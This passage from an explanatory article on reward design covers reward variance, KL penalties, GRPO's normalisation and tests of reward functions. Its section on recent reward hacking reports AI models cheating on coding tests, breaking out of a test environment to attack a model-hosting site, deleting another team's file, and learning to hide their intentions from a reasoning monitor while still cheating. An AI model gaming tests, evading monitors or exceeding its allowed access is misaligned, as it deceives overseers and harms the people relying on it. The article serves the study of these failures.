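| Trained only on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the ground truth reward. With longer training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall because of reward hacking.

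After one pass, the increase in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from very few reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. One reward model had the highest variance every time and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, so it raised the ground truth reward less than others did.

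Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the reward variance by 100, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because developers estimate the gradient from a sample of answers, and larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the overall pattern. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt, or training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad answers.

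*MMR1* (2025) applies Razin and colleagues' theorem by choosing training prompts with high reward variance, and *ReDit* (2025) applies it by adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values. But noise that averages to zero leaves every answer's expected reward unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that such noise speeds up learning.

High variance at the start isn't always enough. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that training can get stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

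probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.5, the best answer has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, while the best answer's grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. As the model concentrates on the mediocre answer, almost everything it writes earns 0.5, so the reward variance falls toward zero.

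Giving the mediocre answer a reward of 0 would avoid this, even though that reward is wrong according to the ground truth. Shang and colleagues likewise show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training if the model is much more likely to write those than fully correct ones. The designer has to weigh this benefit against the preference the middle reward expresses, since lowering that reward also makes the system more willing to risk a wrong answer for a chance at a perfect one.

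### Telling harmless gaps from harmful ones

A small gap is harmless if the worse choice really is only slightly worse. Suppose B = 29 correctly reflects the vase's worth to the owner. A robot that wrongly takes the long route then loses 0.1 points per trip, which is as bad as a one-second delay if a step takes ten seconds. It therefore isn't worth making 30,000 trips to find out which route is better.

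But suppose the owner would wait an hour to save the vase, so that B should be 360. By the owner's standards, the short route is then worth −28 and the long route 5. Each trip by the short route is 33 points worse for the owner, equivalent to five and a half minutes of delay. The written rewards still favour the short route by 0.1.

The reward function for the CARLA driving simulator has a similar problem, because a car loses only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. If two manoeuvres make the same progress and only one ends in a collision, a perfect maximiser avoids the collision. A learner would need estimates accurate to within 0.00001 to be sure of doing the same.

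To find such cases, a designer can collect pairs of outcomes that the owner considers far apart and calculate the difference in discounted return when the agent chooses between them. For the robot, the designer can convert this difference into steps of delay and compare it with how long the owner would wait for the better outcome. If the number of steps is far too small, the designer needs to change the relevant reward or the discount factor.

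If the difference is right but small, the designer can use the formula for n to estimate how many trials the agent needs. When a wrong choice could do serious harm and training won't include that many trials, it may be easier to measure the risk separately, or to simulate the dangerous situation more often while keeping the chance of each result the same.

For a language model, the designer can sample several answers to each prompt and look for prompts where people see a large difference between the answers but the rewards are close. A reward model might give 0.81 to an answer with the correct dose of a medicine and 0.80 to the same answer with ten times the dose. Some training algorithms divide rewards by their spread, which would enlarge this difference, but would do the same to an equally small difference in reward caused by punctuation.

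## How training algorithms change the scale of rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but few trained systems follow the exact best policy. Many agents choose partly at random, and developers usually keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. In both cases the scale of the rewards affects behaviour. Some training algorithms also rescale the rewards before the system learns from them, which can erase a penalty the designer chose carefully.

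### Agents that choose partly at random

In one common model, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), or equivalently e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected return and the temperature τ (tau) is 1/β. With two options, the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where the gap is the difference between their expected returns. At τ = 1, that probability is 52% for a gap of 0.1, 73% for a gap of 1 and 99% for a gap of 5.

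At the junction, the delivery robot's return is 6 for the short route, 5 for the long route and 0 for parking. At τ = 1, it takes the short route 73% of the time and the long route 27%, and parks in about one run in 500. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, it takes the short route more than 99.99% of the time. Dividing τ by ten would have the same effect, because only the ratio of return to temperature appears in the formula. Adding a constant c to all three returns does not change these probabilities, because it multiplies all three terms by the same factor, e^(c/τ).

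The size of a penalty therefore affects how such an agent behaves even when the best option is clear. With a gap of 5 between a safe action and a harmful one, an exact maximiser never picks the harmful action, but the random agent at τ = 1 picks it about 7 times in 1,000. Reducing that to below one in a million requires a gap of about 14.

Some algorithms produce this randomness by adding to each step's reward a bonus of τ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. Skalse and colleagues prove that rescaling the rewards changes the resulting policy here too, unless τ changes with them. The bonus can also reward prolonging an episode. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, so at τ = 2 the bonus is 1.39. If the robot has two equally good ways of pacing at the junction, each step of pacing earns 1.39 and loses 1. With γ = 0.99,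 pacing forever is worth about 39, far more than delivering the parcel.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the version that training started from. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, π_ref(y) the same probability for the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The model should maximise

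Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The weight τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. It is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

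where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = τ log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second subtracts a KL divergence between π and π*, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*.

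The weight τ works like a temperature, except that the agent starts from the reference model's habits instead of from an even choice. The table shows how often the trained model writes the better of two answers:

| Reward gap ÷ τ | Reference model writes it 50% of the time | Reference model writes it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

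In the last column, the better answer starts out one-ninth as likely as the other. It becomes the more likely of the two only when the reward gap exceeds τ × log 9, or about 2.2τ.

If we add a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, each term and Z are multiplied by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. But doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving τ. A developer who switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as far apart and keeps the old τ unintentionally halves the relative strength of the penalty. This can be harmful because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

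### What comparisons between answers leave open

Training a reward model on people's preferences leaves this constant undetermined, because the usual statistical model of preferences uses only differences in reward. Scores of 3 and 2 for a pair of answers predict the same choices as scores of −7 and −8. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy under the KL penalty.

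It does matter if someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps every answer with a positive score for further training. In the case above, the developer would keep both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second, even though the scores don't show which prompt got better answers.

Comparisons do determine the size of the gaps between rewards, but that size depends on how often labellers agree. With the usual formula, a gap of 1 means that labellers pick the better answer 73% of the time. Suppose they prefer an answer without typing errors 99% of the time, but only 73% of them notice which of two answers has the correct dose of a medicine. The gap is then 4.6 for the typing errors and 1 for the dose. If τ = 1 and the reference model writes both versions equally often, the trained model avoids the typing errors 99% of the time and gives the correct dose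 73% of the time, the same percentages as the labellers. At τ = 0.1, it gives the correct dose more than 99.99% of the time. Lowering the penalty τ can therefore make up for a small gap, but it also gives the model more freedom to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Rafailov and colleagues also use the missing constant to simplify training. In the equation for r(y) above, τ log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers. The predicted preference then depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the two answers. Developers can therefore fit the language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement learning method and did at least as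 well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Clipping in early Atari agents

Some algorithms change the rewards before the agent learns from them. When DeepMind researchers trained agents on Atari video games in 2013, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping let them use the same settings for all the games, even though scores differ greatly between games. But it also removed differences in the size of rewards within a game. In Space Invaders, an alien worth 5 points and a ship worth 200 both earned a reward of 1.

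Unlike rescaling, clipping can change the best policy. On the delivery robot's long route, the first four steps earn −1 each, and clipping reduces the last step's reward from 9 to 1. The total is −3. On the short route, the first step earns −1. The second earns 1 if the vase survives and −1 if it breaks, or 0.8 on average, so the total is −0.2. Parking is still worth 0, so the best policy under clipped rewards is to park and never deliver anything.

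### How GRPO rescales rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now a standard algorithm for training language models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program or reward model assigns each a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This number, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises the answer's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

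Suppose two of eight answers are right. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses either 1 or 9:

| | Wrong answer loses 1 | Wrong answer loses 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Right answer minus average | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrong answer minus average | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Advantage of a right answer | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 |

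The larger penalty multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by five, so the advantages don't change. Whenever a group contains only two reward values, and a share ρ of the answers gets the higher one, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the two values are.

Subtracting the average is usually harmless, for the same reason that adding a constant for each prompt is, provided that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. Suppose answers are sampled two at a time, and both get a bonus if they differ. The bonus raises the average by as much as it raises each reward, so the subtraction removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that groups of four keep only a third of such a bonus, and groups of eight keep three sevenths. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters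 to match the spread of people's answers to opinion questions. With two answers per group, subtracting the average made the model settle on the majority's answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credited each answer with its effect on the whole group lowered the error to 0.08.

Dividing by the standard deviation has wider effects, because each group has its own divisor. A designer might multiply the rewards for medical questions by ten to make them count for more. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, GRPO cancels this factor, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. An algorithm that only subtracts the average keeps it.

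The division also introduces weights that the designer did not choose. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work these out for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is

√(k(G − k)) / G

and the size of the update is proportional to this number. Without the division, it is proportional to the number's square. A group with one right answer in eight therefore counts for 66% as much as an evenly split group with the division, and for 44% as much without it. In both cases, a group with all answers right or all wrong teaches the model nothing.

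For large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, instead of the average of p. On this scale, raising p from 1% to 5% on one prompt counts about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 54% on another, whereas the two improvements count equally in the original objective. The change makes no difference if the model can answer every prompt perfectly, but it matters when getting better at some prompts makes the model worse at others.

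Dividing doesn't correct every distortion on hard prompts. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, a right answer should score 0.95 above the model's average. But any group of eight answers that includes a right one averages at least 0.125, so the right answer scores at most 0.875 above the group's average. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that right answers to hard prompts receive too little credit in groups with mixed results, and that in extreme cases this remains true after dividing.

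### Why a model ignored its stated penalty

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train the small model that ignored its stated penalty. They blamed the noise from random thresholds, and other researchers suggested that a single model might be too small to learn several attitudes to risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation in GRPO's division step.

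The threshold t affects the rewards only by setting where the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. This position affects a group's advantages only if the group contains all three outcomes. In counts by He and colleagues, such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Most groups had only one or two distinct rewards, so the penalty had no direct effect on their advantages.

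In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose the model answers once and abstains once, and its answers are right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the model should abstain.

| | Answer is right (60%) | Answer is wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering | 1 | −9 | −3 |
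| Advantage, average subtracted | 0.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Advantage, also divided | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

With the division, training makes answering more likely, even though the designer's rewards favour abstaining. This would happen with any penalty, because the effective threshold is always 50% in groups of two that include one abstention.

He and colleagues removed the division and kept the subtraction. This exposed another problem. The penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 1 at t = 0.5 but 99 at t = 0.99, so prompts with high thresholds could dominate the updates and make training unstable. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering becomes

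(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t)

This is positive exactly when q is above t, so the threshold is the same for every b. At b = 0, the rewards keep their original size. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no reward is larger than 1. The researchers raised b steadily from 0 to 1, which gave the model a strong signal early and smaller updates later.

He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with a threshold stated in each prompt, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the abstention rates for different thresholds became nearly identical during training. Fixing b at 1 had the same effect, while fixing it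 at 0 separated the rates early but made them fluctuate sharply. So the division was one cause of the earlier failure, but removing it did not work with every choice of scale.

With the threshold at zero, the model answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. On competition mathematics, it also responded to threshold differences of just 0.01, including at thresholds up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. At lower thresholds, it mostly dropped wrong answers and kept the right ones.

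Even so, an accuracy of 81% falls short of a threshold of 90%. The shortfall was greatest on SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA on which the model could answer fewer than 5% of the questions. Its accuracy there averaged 38 percentage points below the thresholds, and it would have scored better by abstaining every time. A version of the model with 30 billion parameters had almost the same problem.

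### Small differences that become large

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges differences that the designer meant to be small or that come only from noise. If a group contains two equally good answers and noise makes their rewards differ by 0.01, they get advantages of 1 and −1, the same as a perfect answer and a terrible one would.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, the lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. If the variance falls to a hundredth, the bound becomes a hundred times as high.

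In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removing the division improved an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward. Its win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on one test of instruction following and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. The number of clearly different answers it gave to the same prompt also rose slightly. On mathematics, where a program marked answers as right or wrong without noise, the change made little difference.

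A small guidance bonus can do much more damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on household tasks described in text, with a reward of 10 for success. The models also had to predict what they would observe next, and they gained reward when their predictions improved and lost reward when their predictions got worse. Over an episode, this bonus could add or subtract at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

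In groups where every attempt failed, however, the rewards differed mainly in the bonus. The division then cancels the bonus's size, as in the tied groups of search attempts, so reducing the bonus didn't help. Wang tried maximum bonuses of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. The models had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly. Removing only the division restored the success rate to its level without the bonus. Keeping a bonus small relative to the main reward therefore doesn't prevent this failure when the algorithm rescales rewards separately for each group.

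Rewards that represent a share of people's votes have a similar weakness. Suppose a model recommends lists of films, and each film earns the share of 40 people who suggested it. If one list in a group of eight contains a film that one person suggested, and the other seven contain no suggested films, that list gets an advantage of 2.65. The advantage would be the same if all 40 people had suggested the film. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one training run with such rewards that went out of control after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally when list length was controlled, so this is a risk rather than the usual outcome.

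### When the division helps

Despite these problems, dividing by the standard deviation can make training faster. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain this by treating the division as a way to set the step size. When a prompt's rewards vary little, its gradient is small and changes slowly, so a larger step is safe. When the answers are evenly split, the gradient can change quickly, so a smaller step is better.

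This should help most when prompts differ in difficulty, and their experiments support this. After 300 steps, the division raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easier mathematics questions and 7 points on harder ones. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions. Short runs may not show a difference either. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached almost the same accuracy after 80 steps with and without the division.

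The division can also help when a model has several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports on small models that learned to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, though its average accuracy on the calls was about the same in both cases.

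To make updates steadier while preserving the relative sizes of rewards, a designer can divide every reward by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. All the rewards are then scaled by the same factor, so a penalty of 9 remains nine times as large as a reward of 1. In Ge and colleagues' test of the 7-billion-parameter model on harder questions, this worked better than no division but not as well as a separate divisor for each prompt. When rewards are only 0 or 1, there are no relative sizes to preserve, so the separate divisor may be worth using even though it changes the weight of each prompt. If the designer has chosen the size of a penalty to express a threshold, the batch-wide divisor is safer.

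## Testing whether a reward function captures what was wanted

A designer can choose every number with care and still reward the wrong behaviour. Many such mistakes are visible before training starts. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, one of which is their calculation of how many crashes it allows. Each check could catch a mistake in the delivery robot's rewards:

| | Problem to look for | Example |
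|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance rewards that could change the best policy | 3 points for each step towards the destination, with no loss for a step away |
| 2 | A ranking of two courses of events that people would reverse | A higher return for walking over the cat than for walking round it |
| 3 | The wrong tolerance for risk | Accepting a 14% risk to the vase to save three steps |
| 4 | A loophole the agent can learn | Pacing at the junction to collect points |
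| 5 | A missing outcome | No penalty for harming the cat |
| 6 | Two terms that measure the same outcome | One penalty for breaking the vase and another for the cost of replacing it |
| 7 | Design by trial and error | Raising B after each run until the robot behaves |
| 8 | An incomplete description of the task | No stated value for parking |

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault. Failing any other check is a warning that the designer should look more closely.

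To test for a loophole, the designer takes a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, removes that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the returns of the two runs. The rewards encourage pacing if the robot gets a higher return when it paces before delivering the parcel than when it makes the same trip without pacing.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used guidance rewards and that another two arguably did. These rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight. Good drivers usually do these things, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

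The researchers studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated the guidance from the task's own rewards or discussed whether the guidance could change the best policy. One team did notice that its cars missed the best line round the track because the rewards encouraged them to stay in the middle.

A reward for saving fuel can also conflict with avoiding collisions, but this is less of a problem than a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane. If the owner wants both to save fuel and to avoid collisions, and the weights are right, a better optimiser makes only trades the owner would accept. Nobody wants a car to stay in the centre of the lane for its own sake, so a better optimiser may collect more of that bonus and drive worse overall.

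All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards until the agent drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewards tuned this way may work with one algorithm and fail with another. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error only for tuning guidance rewards that are separate from the task's rewards, and for correcting the task's rewards when the agent's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood something about the task. By that standard, adding a penalty after the robot walks over the cat is legitimate, but lowering the vase penalty because training is slow is not.

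### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Developers usually test a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can make a bad reward function look good, and can make a good one look bad if the training fails.

Suppose the owner's wishes correspond to B = 360, but the designer wrote B = 40. In the original house, the long route is worth 5 and is the best option under both reward functions, so the test doesn't reveal the error. But the short route is worth 4 with B = 40 and −28 with B = 360, while parking is worth 0. So in a house with only the short route, the robot delivers the parcel when the owner would much rather it parked.

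Differences that don't affect how reward functions rank policies have to be removed before the functions are compared. Otherwise, multiplying every reward by ten would make a function look different even though it still ranks policies the same way. Two sets of tiny rewards could also look almost equal while ranking all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues do this with a measure called EPIC. To remove potential-based shaping, they replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with

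R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average runs over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If a designer adds 1 to the potential of s′, the reward for arriving there rises by γ. The average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1, so the term γR(s′, A, S′) falls by γ and the two changes cancel. The potential of s cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

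EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, which doesn't depend on their scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for one reward function when the other is the true one, its loss is at most

16K × (size of the true rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

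K is large if the comparison rarely includes the steps that the two best policies take. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) includes the environment's transition probabilities in the comparison. It first averages the reward over each action's possible outcomes. It then removes shaping, for instance by replacing each reward R with R − V(s) + γV(s′), where V is the expected return under some fixed policy. Finally, it divides the rewards by a measure of their overall size and computes the distance between the two rescaled reward functions.

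If the robot's fixed policy is to park at the junction, the only numbers left are the returns of the three options relative to parking. The table gives the straight-line distance between these numbers and those for the owner's rewards (B = 360), after dividing each set by the square root of the sum of its squares. A distance of 2 means exactly opposite preferences.

| Written rewards | Short, long, park | After rescaling | Distance |
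|---|---|---|---|
| B = 360, all rewards × 10, then a potential of 1,000 in the hall | −280, 50, 0 | −0.98, 0.18, 0 | 0 |
| B = 300 | −22, 5, 0 | −0.98, 0.22, 0 | 0.05 |
| B = 40 | 4, 5, 0 | 0.62, 0.78, 0 | 1.72 |
| B = 20 | 6, 5, 0 | 0.77, 0.64, 0 | 1.81 |

The distance for B = 40 is large, even though its best option is the right one, because switching from parking to the short route raises the written return by 4 but lowers the owner's return by 28.

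Skalse and colleagues measure the most true return that can be lost by switching to a policy with a higher return under the written reward, as a share of the range of true returns. They prove that this worst-case loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance and at least a smaller constant times it. The loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small, which EPIC does not guarantee.

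In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate was 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the true one only by harmless shaping, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true rewards. Estimates like these may be accurate enough to rank reward functions but not to confirm that one captures what was wanted.

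A STARC distance also holds only for the environment where it is measured. In the original house, the distance between the 20-point penalty for breaking the vase and the 2-point penalty for walking past it is 0, but the two penalties lead to different routes when the risk of breaking the vase is higher. A designer who plans to use the robot elsewhere should measure the distance there too.

The larger difficulty is that all these tests need the true reward function, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods, since those that agree are more likely to be right. But reward functions learned from the same labellers may share the labellers' mistakes.

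A simpler test needs only a ranking, which people can supply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when two reward functions rank every pair of courses of events the same way and −1 when they always disagree. This test can miss a penalty of the wrong size. The robot has four possible trips, with returns of 8 for the short route without damage, 5 for the long route, 0 for parking and 8 − B for the short route with a broken vase. Every B above 8 puts the trips in the same order, so comparing a reward function with B = 20 to one with B = 360 would give a score of 1. To detect the difference, the designer has to ask the owner about gambles as well.

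### Why a close proxy can still fail

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when increasing an agent's return under a proxy reward function could lower its return under the true one. They call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward function.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms with a higher proxy return is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one.

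This holds only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can also choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 but is worth 1.5, so switching from this policy to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return while leaving the owner worse off.

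Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward function does. An unhackable proxy that distinguishes between policies can therefore differ from the true rewards only by the harmless changes classified earlier, such as rescaling and shaping.

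A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Slightly changing a random policy's action probabilities can move these weights in any direction the environment allows. Unless the proxy and true returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy return doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them.

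If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the weights for the policies must not all lie on one line. It also proves that errors in a model of the environment cause a similar problem, so an agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator can favour the wrong policy even if its rewards are correct.

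Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will always be hackable when compared with everything people care about. But they call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the true difference between two policies is negligible or training would never find those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function counts as hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot is unlikely to do that.

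*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of a hackable proxy, from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition compares the proxy with the true reward using a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

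Such a correlation can break down as the agent gets better at maximising the proxy. A very high proxy return can come from good behaviour or from a flaw in the proxy. Good behaviour often has a natural limit, such as how fast a boat can finish a race, but the return from exploiting a flaw may have no limit. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The harder an agent searches for high returns, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite two studies in which the true return first rose with the proxy return, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. One of the studies tested deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five.

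### Reward hacking in recent models

Language models that write software now do this with the tests that check their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects measurements of this by developers and outside evaluators.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a model tried to reward hack one task 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test.

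The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

The newest models may be much better. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing its own comparison in December 2026. Its test for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent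 that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These percentages come from different tasks with different opportunities to cheat, so they don't form a trend. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, with exceptions for particular developers' models, and one that found the opposite. In another study in the survey, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began cheating on harder versions, so a low rate on known scenarios doesn't rule out more cheating on harder tasks.

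A learned reward can also contain a flaw that nobody would think to test for. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which strengthened the tendency.

Developers can look for such problems by having a second AI read the reasoning a model writes out. But this works less well if they also use the second AI's verdict as a reward. In research that Rogero describes, models trained this way could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

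### How much information a safe objective might need

Developers have usually been able to fix a faulty reward once they noticed the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this would not be enough for a sufficiently capable agent.

In their model, an outcome is the full sequence of the agent's future observations, and the designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward of at most 1. The designer writes a fixed proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

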